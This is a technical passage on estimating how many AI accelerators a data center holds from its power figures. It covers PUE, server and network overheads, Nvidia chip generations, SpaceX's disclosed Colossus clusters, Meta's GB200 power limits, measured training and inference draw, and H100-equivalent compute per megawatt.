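A peak PUE between 1.1 and 1.5 is reasonable for a large, new AI data center. The low end is Nvidia's claim for full liquid cooling, and the high end allows for a hot climate or a less efficient design. At 300 MW of facility power, IT power could be 200 to 273 MW. An analyst who knew nothing else about the site could use 1.3, which gives 231 MW and is at most about 15% off in either direction.

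Knowing the operator helps in choosing a PUE. If a hyperscaler runs the building and its peak PUE is between 1.1 and 1.25, using 1.2 gives an error in IT power of no more than about 8%. The error can be much larger at an older site. Dietrich and Donnellan found that 67% of facilities with more than 20 MW of power demand had a PUE below 1.5, so a third were at 1.5 or higher. If the true PUE were 1.7, assuming 1.3 would overestimate IT power by 31%.

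A poor choice of PUE therefore usually distorts a power estimate less than the other errors do. Epoch's IT power figures have an 80% range that extends a factor of 1.4 either way, while the 15% error is a factor of less than 1.2. PUE adds no error to a chip count based on cooling equipment or disclosed chips.

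## Power per accelerator, with its share of servers, network and storage

A 300 MW site with a peak PUE of 1.2 has 250 MW of IT power, enough to run about 172,000 H100s. Dividing 250 MW by Nvidia's 700 W rating for the H100 gives 357,000, but that leaves out the rest of each server, the network, storage and management machines, which together use slightly more power than the chips do. The first formula accounts for this extra power through server overhead and IT overhead.

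### From the chip to the server

Nvidia defines TDP as a power level for planning cooling and infrastructure, "not a prediction of observed workload power". Operators can run chips below their TDP, but a capacity estimate has to start from a fixed rating. Nvidia also uses the term for larger equipment, including a whole rack and a group of eight racks, but the formula uses the rating of a single chip.

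In the 10.2 kW DGX H100 server, the eight GPUs account for 5.6 kW. The other 4.6 kW goes to general-purpose processors, memory, network cards, the switches that link the GPUs, fans, and losses in the power supplies. Each GPU's share of the server is 1,275 W, so the server overhead is 1,275 / 700, or 1.82.

In a GB200 NVL72, the whole rack counts as the server. It has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, two processors, six network cards and drives, according to Nvidia's reference design (2025). Nine more trays hold the switches that connect the 72 GPUs. Patel and Nishball put the power of each GPU at 1,200 W, or 86.4 kW for all 72. If the rack needs 132 kW, each GPU's share is 1,833 W and the server overhead is 1.53.

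The rack's 132 kW figure is less certain than the H100 server's rating. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that blogs about data center hardware, gives 120 to 140 kW, while Epoch AI's published factors imply 132 kW. The rack's power supply design supports Epoch's figure. Each rack has eight power shelves that can deliver up to 33 kW each, so four would supply exactly 132 kW, and the other four are presumably spare. Dividing the full 264 kW of shelf capacity by the rack's 72 GPUs would therefore give twice the correct power per GPU.

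Meta has published an unusually detailed breakdown of what surrounds a GPU. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta designed its own racks, with 36 GPUs in each, and planned to run the GPUs at 960 W. Dividing the power budget of one rack by 36 gives these amounts:

| Part of the rack | Watts per GPU |
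|---|---|
| GPU and its memory | 960 |
| Switches linking the GPUs | 261 |
| General-purpose processor and its memory | 100 |
| Losses in the power supplies | 62 |
| Drives, fans and small parts | 30 |
| Network cards, optical parts and everything else | 142 |
| Total | 1,555 |

Meta keeps some of the entries confidential, so the 142 W is what remains after subtracting the others from the total. The internal switches take far more power than the processors, even though Meta installed one processor per GPU where Nvidia's design has one for every two. Fans use only about 8 W per GPU, because liquid cools most of the rack. (The fans that cool the liquid are in separate racks.)

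Meta then budgets about 10% less than the total because it expects that the parts will rarely all peak together. Even with the GPUs at their full 1,200 W, it allows only 56.2 kW per rack, or 1,561 W per GPU, which gives a server overhead of 1.30, well below 1.53. Some of the difference comes from the 10% reduction and the rest from Meta's lower allowances for individual parts.

### From the server to all IT equipment

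Server overhead includes the switches inside a GB200 rack, while IT overhead includes the switches that connect racks to each other. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design.

The reference design allows 1.2 MW for a unit of eight racks and their network, storage and management equipment. Eight racks at 132 kW come to 1,056 kW, so the unit is allowed 1.136 times the power of its racks (1,200 / 1,056). Epoch probably arrived at 1.14 this way, although it doesn't show the calculation. The unit holds 576 GPUs, so each accounts for 2,083 W of IT power. Multiplying the rack power per GPU, 1,833 W, by 1.14 gives nearly the same result, 2,090 W.

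Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs*, another design for the same equipment, has a slightly lower IT overhead of 1.11. It specifies 48 GPU racks at 130 kW and 48 support racks at 14 kW, so the support racks add 11% to the GPU racks' power.

Meta's budget suggests a higher value. Its network between racks takes 11.1 kW for every 72 GPUs, or 154 W per GPU, which is about 11% of the power of the GPU racks. Storage, data-processing servers and other support services add about another 10%. Together they bring IT overhead to roughly 1.21. Ardestani and colleagues also list 10 MW of "region turn-up power" without explaining it. If that power also goes to IT equipment, the overhead is closer to 1.3.

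Meta's network needs more power than Nvidia's for two reasons. Meta gave each GPU twice the bandwidth between racks because it expected the site to become part of a 1 GW cluster. A network for tens of thousands of GPUs also needs more layers of switches than a network for 576, and the third layer accounts for 4.5 of Meta's 11.1 kW. An IT overhead of 1.14 may therefore be too low for the largest training clusters, because Nvidia's eight-rack unit doesn't represent their networks well. Using 1.14 when the true value is 1.21 would make the chip count 6% too high.

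Meta's budget is also a check on the two overheads combined. The site has 60 main switchboards. Meta had historically assumed 2.5 MW of IT power for each, which gives the 150 MW it quotes for the site. It planned this site at 2.7 MW each, which gives 162 MW. It calculated that the site could hold 74,000 GB200s at 1,200 W or 108,000 H100s at 700 W. With Epoch's factors, 150 MW would support about 71,800 GB200s or 103,200 H100s, and 162 MW would support about 77,500 or 111,500. All four counts are within 5% of Meta's.

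Meta's and Epoch's figures for total power per GPU roughly agree because Meta's server overhead is lower than Epoch's but its IT overhead is higher. Both ratios depend on where the operator draws the line between a server and the equipment around it, and on how much slack it plans for. The total is less sensitive to these choices, but an analyst who takes the two ratios from different sources could get a total that is too high or too low. For example, combining Meta's server overhead with Epoch's IT overhead would give only 1,780 W per GB200, and a GPU count about 17% higher than using both of Epoch's ratios.

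Meta installed 83,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 mainly because it limited each one to 960 W. That limit was an operating choice that no one could have predicted from either overhead.

### Power by generation

The table applies an IT overhead of 1.14 to each generation of Nvidia accelerator, so all the values in the last column are estimates.

| Accelerator | TDP (W) | Server power per chip (W) | Server overhead | IT power per chip (W, estimated) |
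|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, server of eight | 400 | 813 | 2.03 | 926 |
| H100, server of eight | 700 | 1,275 | 1.82 | 1,454 |
| B200, server of eight | 1,000 | 1,788 | 1.79 | 2,038 |
| GB200, rack of 72 | 1,200 | 1,833 (estimated) | 1.53 | 2,090 |
| GB300, rack of 72 | 1,400 | 2,000 (SpaceX's filing) | 1.43 | 2,280 |
| Vera Rubin, rack of 72 | 2,300 (reported) | 3,153 | 1.37 | 3,594 |
| Other makers' chips | varies | not calculated separately | not calculated separately | 1.74 × TDP |

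The A100 values come from Nvidia's ratings of 400 W for the chip and 6.5 kW for a server with eight chips. For the B200, Nvidia rates the chip at 1,000 W, and IntuitionLabs gives 14.3 kW for the server.

The GB300 row has weaker sources. The 1,400 W figure comes from Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, a vendor's blog post that also claims a single GB200 rack needs 2.4 MW of cooling, about 18 times the rack's own power. SpaceX reported the server figure for a cluster it had built, so it is not a manufacturer's rating.

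Server power per GPU also depends on the system around the chip. In Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, four DGX B300 servers share a rack that uses about 56 kW. That is 14 kW per server, or 1,750 W for each of its eight GPUs. SpaceX's GB300 racks use GPUs of the same generation, but the DGX figure is an eighth lower. An analyst who knows that a site has "B300s" still needs to know which kind of server they are in.

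For Vera Rubin, the rack power figure is firmer than the chip's rating, which has changed during development. Nvidia gives 227 kW for a rack at its highest power setting, or 3,153 W for each of its 72 GPUs. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, gives a range of about 190 to 230 kW or more per rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reported an increase in the chip's rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kW. Multiplying the older rating by a combined overhead of 1.74 would give 3,132 W per GPU and a chip count about 15% too high.

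Server overhead falls from 2.03 to 1.37 down the table because GPU power has grown faster than the power used by the equipment around each GPU. Between the H100 and Vera Rubin, TDP rises by 1,600 W, while power for the rest of the server rises by only 278 W per GPU, from 575 to 853 W. Liquid cooling also reduces overhead by removing most of the fans. A server overhead calculated for an older generation therefore tends to be too high for a newer one.

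This matters most for chips from Google, Amazon and other makers. Epoch calculates server overhead from data sheets for Nvidia's chips, but for all other servers it multiplies TDP by 1.74, a combined factor for both overheads taken from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. A chip rated at 1,000 W in one of these servers would therefore need 1,740 W of IT power. This estimate is less reliable for systems that differ more from Nvidia's rack.

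The differences among Nvidia's systems give some idea of the possible error. The 1.74 factor would give 1,218 W for the H100, making the count 19% too high, and 4,002 W for Vera Rubin, making the count 10% too low. A TPU or Trainium system could differ from the GB200 by as much as these do, or more, because Google and Amazon design their own servers and networks. The result also depends on the TDP, which also has to be estimated if the maker hasn't published it.

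The combined factor already includes the 1.14. Applying IT overhead again would raise it to 1.98 and make the count 12% too low.

### The SpaceX filing

Few companies disclose both the number of chips in a cluster and the power they need. SpaceX did so when it prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three clusters that were already running and one under construction:

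| Cluster | Accelerators | "Compute power" (MW) | Power per accelerator (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first cluster | about 100,000 H100s | about 130 | 1.3 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | about 110,000 GB200s | about 210 | 1.9 |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 | 2.0 |
| Colossus 2, next phase | at least 220,000 GB300s | over 400 | about 1.8 |

The last row is only a rough guide because both of its figures are minimums. The other rows are close to the server power in the makers' ratings. SpaceX's 1,300 W per H100 is 2% above the 1,275 W of a DGX H100, and its 1,909 W per GB200 is 4% above the estimate of 1,833 W. SpaceX rounded its figures, so a difference of a few percent means little.

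Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get IT power. For the first cluster at Colossus 2, 210 MW of server power gives 239 MW of IT power. Adding the second cluster brings server power to 430 MW and IT power to 490 MW, and the next phase brings them to 830 MW and 946 MW. Epoch's IT power estimates for January, April and June 2026 are therefore SpaceX's figures with 14% added, so they aren't independent evidence that 14% is the right amount to add.

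SpaceX calculates a similar measure, "Nameplate Compute Draw", by multiplying the number of installed GPUs by their "all-in power draw". The measure excludes cooling, losses in power distribution, lighting and other facility overhead, but SpaceX doesn't say whether it includes network switches or storage. "All-in" could mean everything in the server or everything in the computer halls.

The ratings support Epoch's reading. If 1,300 W covered all the IT equipment for an H100, only 25 W would be left for the network and storage after the server's 1,275 W. For a GB200, about 76 W would be left, which is half of what Meta's network alone uses per GPU. But this argument holds only if SpaceX budgeted for the full rated power of its servers. Meta budgets much less, and if SpaceX did the same, its 1.9 kW could include a network.

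On that second reading, Colossus 2 had 830 MW of IT power in June rather than 946 MW. Epoch's cooling and turbine estimates for that month, about 850 and 900 MW, fall between the two figures, so they don't show which reading is right. The second reading lowers IT power by 12% but doesn't change the chip count, which SpaceX disclosed directly.

SpaceX's filing gives a total Nameplate Compute Draw of 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 on March 31, 2026. The first two clusters at Colossus 2 account for 430 MW of this. Epoch's figure of 340 MW of IT power for Colossus 1 corresponds to about 298 MW of server power, which brings the sum to about 728 MW. The remaining 270 MW or so may be for next-phase GPUs that were installed but not yet running, since the measure counts all installed chips. Epoch's figure for Colossus 1 may also be too low.

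### GPUs, superchips and dies

SpaceX calls its accelerators "GB200 processors", which could mean either individual GPUs or Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", modules that each combine two B200 GPUs with one general-purpose processor. A GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips and therefore 72 GPUs. If the 110,000 processors were superchips, the cluster would have 220,000 GPUs.

The power figure rules out 220,000 GPUs, because 210 MW would give each one only 955 W for its share of the entire server, less than the 1,200 W rating of the GPU alone. With 110,000 GPUs, each would get 1,909 W, which is close to the rack's rating per GPU. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean individual GPUs, even when they write something like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips". It still cross-checks each case. When both the power and the count are reported, dividing the power by the count is an easy check.

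Counting CPUs is not a reliable alternative, because the number of GPUs per CPU varies. Nvidia's standard rack has one CPU for every two GPUs, while Meta's has one for each GPU. If a report counted Meta's CPUs as superchips, readers would expect twice as many GPUs as there are.

A large GPU can consist of several dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside one package, and Nvidia has used both dies and packages as the unit in its product names. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* describes a rack called Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX, with 144 standard Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. Nvidia's current product page lists a Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 Rubin GPUs and the same 36 processors. The 144 in the older name is the number of dies, while the 72 in the newer one is the number of packages, each containing two dies.

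The 227 kW rack has 36 superchips, 72 GPUs or 144 dies, depending on the unit counted, so the power per unit is about 6.3 kW, 3.2 kW or 1.6 kW. Any of these units works in the formula if the TDP and the computing rate refer to the same one. The count will be wrong if an analyst combines the number of dies from a product name with the TDP of a package from a data sheet.

The same problem affects comparisons between generations. Introl describes a later rack, the NVL576, as having 576 dies and using 600 kW, or 1,042 W per die. The fair comparison is with Vera Rubin's 1,576 W per die, because using its 3,153 W per GPU would overstate the saving. Introl also calls the NVL576's dies "GPUs" when it says that each blade holds eight, since four groups of 18 blades would then hold 576.

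### Checking a company's conversion

When a company announces how many GPUs a given amount of power will support, the power per GPU can show which kind of megawatt it means. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, proposes 5 MW units of 1,152 Vera Rubin GPUs, repeated up to 1 GW. That is 4,340 W per GPU, about 20% more than the 3,594 W of IT power in the table.

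The extra 20% makes sense if the 5 MW is facility power. A unit has 16 racks of 72 GPUs, which need 3.63 MW at 227 kW per rack. An IT overhead of 1.14 raises this to 4.14 MW. Dividing 5 MW by 4.14 MW gives a peak PUE of 1.21, almost the same as Epoch's default for hyperscalers. If the 5 MW were IT power, the IT overhead would have to be 1.38, far higher than in Nvidia's and Vertiv's designs for the GB200. Supermicro also includes cooling towers in the package, which fits with the 5 MW being facility power.

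The match doesn't prove that 1.14 and 1.2 are both correct for Vera Rubin. An IT overhead of 1.25 would fit equally well with a peak PUE of 1.1, which Nvidia claims is possible with this system. Supermicro may also have rounded up to 5 MW to leave some margin.

At Supermicro's ratio, 1 GW of facility power supports about 230,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. An analyst who applied the 1.9 kW per GPU from SpaceX's GB200 cluster would get about 524,000. Most of that error comes from using the wrong generation of chip, and the rest from treating facility power as server power.

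## Rated power, power limits and measured draw

The first formula divides by TDP, so it underestimates the number of GPUs at a site like Meta's, which limits 1,200 W chips to 960 W. It also underestimates the number if the megawatt figure is a site's average consumption, because chips draw less than their TDP much of the time.

TDP is the manufacturer's power rating for a chip. The power limit is the most that the operator's settings allow the chip to draw, and it can be lower than the TDP. Reserved power is the part of the site's capacity that the operator sets aside for a rack, including the equipment around the GPUs. Measured draw is the power the equipment actually uses, which changes from second to second. Meta reserved 49.2 kW for each rack of 36 GPUs, or 1,367 W per GPU, including its share of the rack's other equipment.

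A power limit has no effect on a chip that already draws less than the limit. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), limits of 500 and 600 W had no effect on Nvidia Blackwell cards answering one request at a time, because the cards drew only about 420 W. A 400 W limit saved power without slowing the cards, but at 300 W their throughput fell by a factor of 3.1.

### Why Meta chose 960 W

Meta had a fixed amount of electricity and wanted to get as much training out of it as possible. Ardestani and colleagues describe how it chose the power limit 6 to 12 months before the GPUs were generally available, using vendor data and simulations. They assumed that the cluster would do pre-training, the long first stage of training, because it needs the most power. The calculation has two parts:

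Cluster throughput = number of GPUs × throughput per GPU

Number of GPUs = IT power of the site / IT power reserved per GPU

A lower limit lets more GPUs fit but slows each one down, so Meta looked for the limit with the highest product.

In the simulations, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W reduced each GPU's power by 17% but its throughput by only 5%. A GPU spends part of a training run moving data to and from memory or waiting for other GPUs, and neither depends much on the power limit in this range. Memory bandwidth is the same at 1,000 W as at 1,200 W, though it drops by 15% at 800 W. Large matrix multiplications slow down, and at 900 W the GPU's overall throughput was 12% lower. With the extra GPUs included, cluster throughput rose by 9% at 1,000 W and 6% at 900 W. Meta put the best setting at about 1,000 W and planned for 960 W, or 80% of TDP.

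Meta's comparison with the H100 starts from the same nominal 150 MW:

| | H100 at 700 W | GB200 at 960 W | GB200 at 1,200 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power budget per rack | 17.7 kW for 16 GPUs | 49.6 kW for 36 GPUs | 56.2 kW for 36 GPUs |
| GPUs that fit | 108,000 | 86,000 | 74,000 |
| Throughput per GPU (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Cluster throughput (H100 cluster = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

With the planned 86,000 GPUs, the 960 W limit raises cluster throughput by about 11% over 1,200 W, and the GB200 cluster does 1.9 times the work of the H100 cluster. Meta installed only about 83,000 because of other constraints, such as the number of connections on its network switches. If each has 2.4 times the throughput of an H100, they would do about 1.84 times the work of the H100 cluster and 8% more than 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 W.

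The comparison with the H100 may also favor the newer chip slightly. Meta lists 8% extra IT power for the GB200 plans and none for the H100 plan. If the H100 count leaves out that power, the advantage at equal power is closer to 1.8.

### How many more chips a lower limit allows

Lowering the GPU power limit by 20% reduces IT power per GPU by less than 20%, because the other processors, switches and storage need about as much power as before. At its full rating, a GB200 requires 2,090 W of IT power, with 1,200 W for the GPU and 890 W for other equipment. Lowering the GPU's part to 960 W brings the total to 1,850 W, so the same site can hold 13% more GPUs. With 250 MW of IT power, that means about 135,000 instead of 120,000. Reducing the whole 2,090 W by 20%, as if the GPUs used all of it, would overstate the count at about 150,000, or 25% more than at the full rating.

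Meta's rack budgets also give 13%, since 56.2 / 49.6 is 1.13. Its published counts of 86,000 and 74,000 GPUs differ by 16%. But the rack budget for 1,200 W works out to about 76,000 GPUs, so the 74,000 may reflect another constraint or an error.

The adjusted figure of 1,850 W also agrees well with what Meta built. It gives about 81,000 GPUs for 150 MW of IT power and 88,000 for the 162 MW that Meta planned to use, compared with the 83,000 installed. The full TDP gave 72,000 and 78,000.

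Outsiders seldom know what power limit an operator has set. SpaceX's 1.9 kW per GB200 leaves enough power for its GPUs to run at 1,200 W, so not every operator lowers the limit as Meta did. But lower settings are easy to adopt, and Nvidia supplies a low-power profile called Max-Q. On one inference workload in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), Max-Q reduced average power by about 12% and made responses about 3% slower. If the operator of a GB200 site chose a limit like Meta's, the true GPU count could be 13% higher than an estimate based on TDP.

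### Reserving less than the equipment could draw

An operator can also fit more chips by reserving less power for the rest of the rack. Meta, for example, assumed that drives would run at 60% of their maximum power and the switches linking the GPUs at 90%, and then applied its 10% reduction to the whole rack. Without any of these reductions, a GB200 rack would have needed 72.1 kW instead of 49.2 kW.

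Meta's H100 budget is lower than Nvidia's rating too. At 17.7 kW for 16 GPUs, it comes to 1,106 W each, while a DGX H100 server has a rating of 1,275 W per GPU. That alone allows 15% more GPUs for the same server power, with no reduction in their 700 W limit. (Meta designs its own servers, so part of the difference may be in the equipment.)

This is safe only if the operator can prevent long overloads, because circuit breakers tolerate only short ones. A panel that feeds several racks can exceed its rating by 10% for 17 minutes, but at 40% over, its breaker trips within a minute. Meta's Dimmer software averages the power over seven seconds and lowers the GPUs' power limits when a panel or switchboard gets close to 97% of its capacity. In a large training job, slowing all the GPUs slightly is better than slowing a few of them a lot, because the others have to wait for the slowest.

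Once the racks were running, Meta found that their power supplies had been overstating consumption. It corrected the readings and raised the power limit to 1,020 W, which improved performance by 2 to 3% without changing the number of GPUs. The limit the operator planned for therefore matters more for a chip count than the current limit.

Some capacity may also go unused. Meta couldn't spread its racks perfectly evenly over the switchboards, which left 5 to 10% of the power unusable by GPUs. An analyst who assumes every megawatt supports chips will overcount them at such a site, which partly offsets the undercount from using TDP.

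### What H100 servers draw during training

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, compared the 10.2 kW rating of an eight-GPU H100 server with its measured draw. They combined two sets of data. Brookhaven National Laboratory had measured one server at five-minute intervals. The cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud had recorded power about every two seconds on 1 to 64 servers for the industry benchmark MLPerf. Together, the data contain 116,646 readings from nine training workloads, including these six:

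| Workload | Servers | Average per server (kW) | Highest reading (kW) | Average as share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 64 | 7.67 | 8.45 | 75% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 64 | 5.91 | 8.76 | 58% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 8 | 7.73 | 8.73 | 76% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 1 | 7.79 | 8.42 | 76% |
| ResNet image classifier, large batches | 1 | 5.76 | 6.48 | 56% |
| ResNet image classifier, small batches | 1 | 4.60 | 5.02 | 45% |

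No workload averaged more than 76% of the rating, and the highest single reading was 86%. A stress test that ran the GPUs and processors at full load drew only 8.4 kW. An idle server drew 1.8 kW.

The 64-server Llama run had a low average power draw despite having the highest peak. It lasted only about two minutes, so starting up and finishing probably took much of that time. In the ResNet run with small batches, the GPUs were busy 36% of the time, probably because they kept waiting for data.

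Newkirk and colleagues estimated training energy by multiplying the server's rated power by the training time, and were off by 37% on average. When they used the GPUs' TDP alone, which leaves out the rest of the server, they were off by 27%. The model they fitted to the measurements reduced the error to about 11%.

The largest run covered 512 GPUs, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Draw may differ at that scale or with liquid cooling. The measurements still support Meta's tighter H100 budget, because the highest reading comes to 1,095 W per GPU, just under the 1,106 W that Meta reserved.

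A server can draw well below its rated power even when its GPUs are close to theirs. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured the power draw of one of the eight GPUs in B200 and B300 servers. The GPU drew 92 to 97% of its TDP when running a large vision transformer, an image model built on the same architecture as language models, and 36 to 80% when running older types of image model. The paper attributes the difference to the older models splitting their work into many small operations, which leave the GPU idle in between, whereas the transformer uses a few large operations that keep it busy.

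### Training and inference

In measurements, training does not always draw more power than inference. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, tested both on Kestrel, a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. Each of its GPU servers has four H100s and two CPUs. The researchers measured the power draw of these chips every tenth of a second, excluding fans, memory and network equipment. The chips in each server have a combined rating of 3.52 kW and drew about 420 W when idle.

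Power draw during inference with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model leveled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kW, or about 80% of the rating, once requests came in fast enough. Draw fluctuated much more in the training workloads. When 16 servers trained an image generator, their total draw swung between about 12 and 48 kW, or 21 to 85% of their combined rating.

Vercellino and colleagues then used the measurements to simulate a year at two data centers. The one for training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) never drew more than about 73% of its rated IT power, even with every server in use. The one for inference peaked at 80%. When an average of 80% of the servers were in use, the training site drew an average of 59% of its rated IT power and the inference site 66%.

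A frontier training run probably draws more power than these results suggest. The fine-tuning test gave each GPU only one example at a time and kept some of the data in the processors' memory, so the GPUs often had to wait. Vercellino and colleagues also cite cloud data center measurements by P. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), who found that training clusters peaked within about 3% of their available power, while inference clusters left about 21% unused. GPUs in a training job tend to peak together because they work in step.

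For inference, power draw depends mostly on how busy the servers are. *WattGPU* (2026) compared the measured power of GPUs running 42 language models with their TDP. TDP was a good estimate when the GPUs had a large batch of requests to process, with a median error of 4.4%. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) studied servers that received requests over time and found that assuming constant rated power overestimated energy use more than 3.5-fold.

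GPUs can draw a lot of power without doing useful work. To protect the grid from sudden swings in power demand, Meta fills pauses in training with dummy calculations that can draw nearly 800 W per GPU.

### Average consumption as a share of capacity

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically consume 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, and attributes the gap to idle time and maintenance. The H100 measurements suggest that a bigger cause may be servers drawing less than their rated power even while training. For example, a server that trains a model 90% of the time at 7.79 kW and sits idle at 1.8 kW for the rest averages 7.19 kW, or 70% of its 10.2 kW rating. If it drew the full 10.2 kW while training, it would average 92%, so most of the gap in this example comes from the lower draw during training.

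The share also depends on how tightly the operator reserves power. Meta budgets 8.85 kW for eight H100 GPUs, and the same 7.19 kW average is 81% of that. A site that runs close to 80% of its capacity may therefore have tighter power budgets, rather than busier machines, than one at 60%. Cooling power reserved for hot days slightly widens the gap between average draw and capacity at both sites.

Even a site's highest recorded demand may be below its capacity, as it was in the Kestrel simulations. Newkirk and colleagues quote a grid planner who had the reverse problem. When a facility claimed to have 100 MW of IT load, the planner didn't know how much electricity it would really use.

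### Which divisor to use

Capacity in megawatts should be paired with rated or reserved power per chip, and average consumption with average draw per chip. The overheads in the first formula apply to capacities, since Epoch AI defines them for a data center at peak operation. The table gives the divisor for each kind of figure, using an IT overhead of 1.14 and, for facility figures, a peak PUE of 1.2.

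| Megawatt figure | Divisor for each accelerator | H100 (W) | GB200 (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | TDP × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE | 1,745 | 2,508 |
| IT power | TDP × server overhead × IT overhead | 1,454 | 2,090 |
| IT power, with a known limit of 80% of TDP | Power limit + unchanged power of other equipment | 1,314 | 1,850 |
| Server power | TDP × server overhead | 1,275 | 1,833 |
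| Average facility consumption | 60 to 80% of the divisor for facility power | 1,050–1,400 | 1,500–2,010 |

Suppose a utility reports that a site full of H100s used 1.84 million MWh last year, an average of 210 MW. Dividing by 1,745 W per GPU gives 120,000 GPUs. If the site ran at 70% of its capacity, its facility power is 300 MW and the correct count is 172,000, so the first answer is 30% too low. Using Epoch's whole range gives 150,000 to 201,000 GPUs.

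This works only if the site had the same equipment all year. If half the GPUs arrived in July, the annual average still gives too low a count, so the analyst needs monthly figures from after the last servers started up.

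## Which chips are installed, and how much computing each megawatt buys

In August 2026, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, had about 18% as much IT power as Colossus 2 but only about 7% as much computing capacity. The chips account for the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators, while Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on another site in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may use, add two more comparisons. The last column divides each site's computing capacity, in H100-equivalents (H100e), by its IT power:

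| Site | Accelerators | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 | 476 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 | 557 |
| Google Omaha | Four generations of Google TPU | 199,000 | 237 | 840 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,175 |

Epoch now estimates that Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW, or 1,184 H100e per megawatt. That ratio has barely changed, but the new estimate lowers Horinger's share of Colossus 2's computing to 5.5%.

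These ratios mostly reflect assumptions about which chips are installed. At the first three sites, Epoch estimated the power and then calculated the computing capacity by assuming a type of chip, so dividing capacity by power largely recovers that chip's specifications. Colossus 2 is the only site whose owner disclosed the number of GPUs. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared the hardware itself and found that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per watt as Huawei's 384-chip system. That gap is similar to those in the table, where Colossus 2 has 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger and 2.1 times as much as Bayin Ulanqab.

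### The H100-equivalent

The unit converts the chips at a site into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak rate of arithmetic:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

The 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster at Colossus 2 come to 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each.

"8-bit" is the length of the numbers the chip works with. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits and 989 trillion at 16 bits. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rate because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers. For older chips without an 8-bit floating-point mode, such as the A100, it uses the 8-bit integer rate.

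A chip's advertised rate is often twice the useful one. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero if the developer has set enough of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, which is called sparsity. Nvidia normally quotes the rate with sparsity, which is 3.958 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the H100. Epoch halves this figure because, as far as it knows, frontier training runs don't use sparsity. An analyst has to halve every sparse rate, or comparisons with chips whose rates are quoted without sparsity will be off by a factor of two.

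Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* may compare a sparse rate with an ordinary one. It lists Huawei's planned Ascend 960DT at 2 quadrillion 8-bit FLOP/s and Nvidia's H200, from 2023, at 4 quadrillion, and concludes that Huawei will still be well behind. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, so its 4 quadrillion is the sparse figure. If Huawei's 2 quadrillion is an ordinary rate, the two chips have the same arithmetic rate.

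Combining H100e per chip with the IT power per chip from the first formula gives the computing each generation provides per megawatt:

| Accelerator | H100e per chip | IT power per chip (W) | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 926 | 340 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | about 1,380 (implied by Bayin Ulanqab) | 557 |
| H100 | 1 | 1,454 | 690 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2,280 | 1,110 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2,090 | 1,210 |
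| Vera Rubin | 8.8 | 3,594 | 2,460 |

The per-chip values for the A100 and 910C follow from the counts in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses Epoch's conversion. The Vera Rubin value uses the 17.5 quadrillion FLOP/s that Tom's Hardware lists. This is probably an ordinary rate, because it is exactly half the chip's 4-bit training rate.

A newer chip does not always provide more H100e per megawatt. The GB300 needs more power than the GB200 but has about the same 8-bit rate. At Colossus 2, the first cluster provides about 1,160 H100e per megawatt, and the second, which uses GB300s, provides about 1,110.

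### What H100-equivalents leave out

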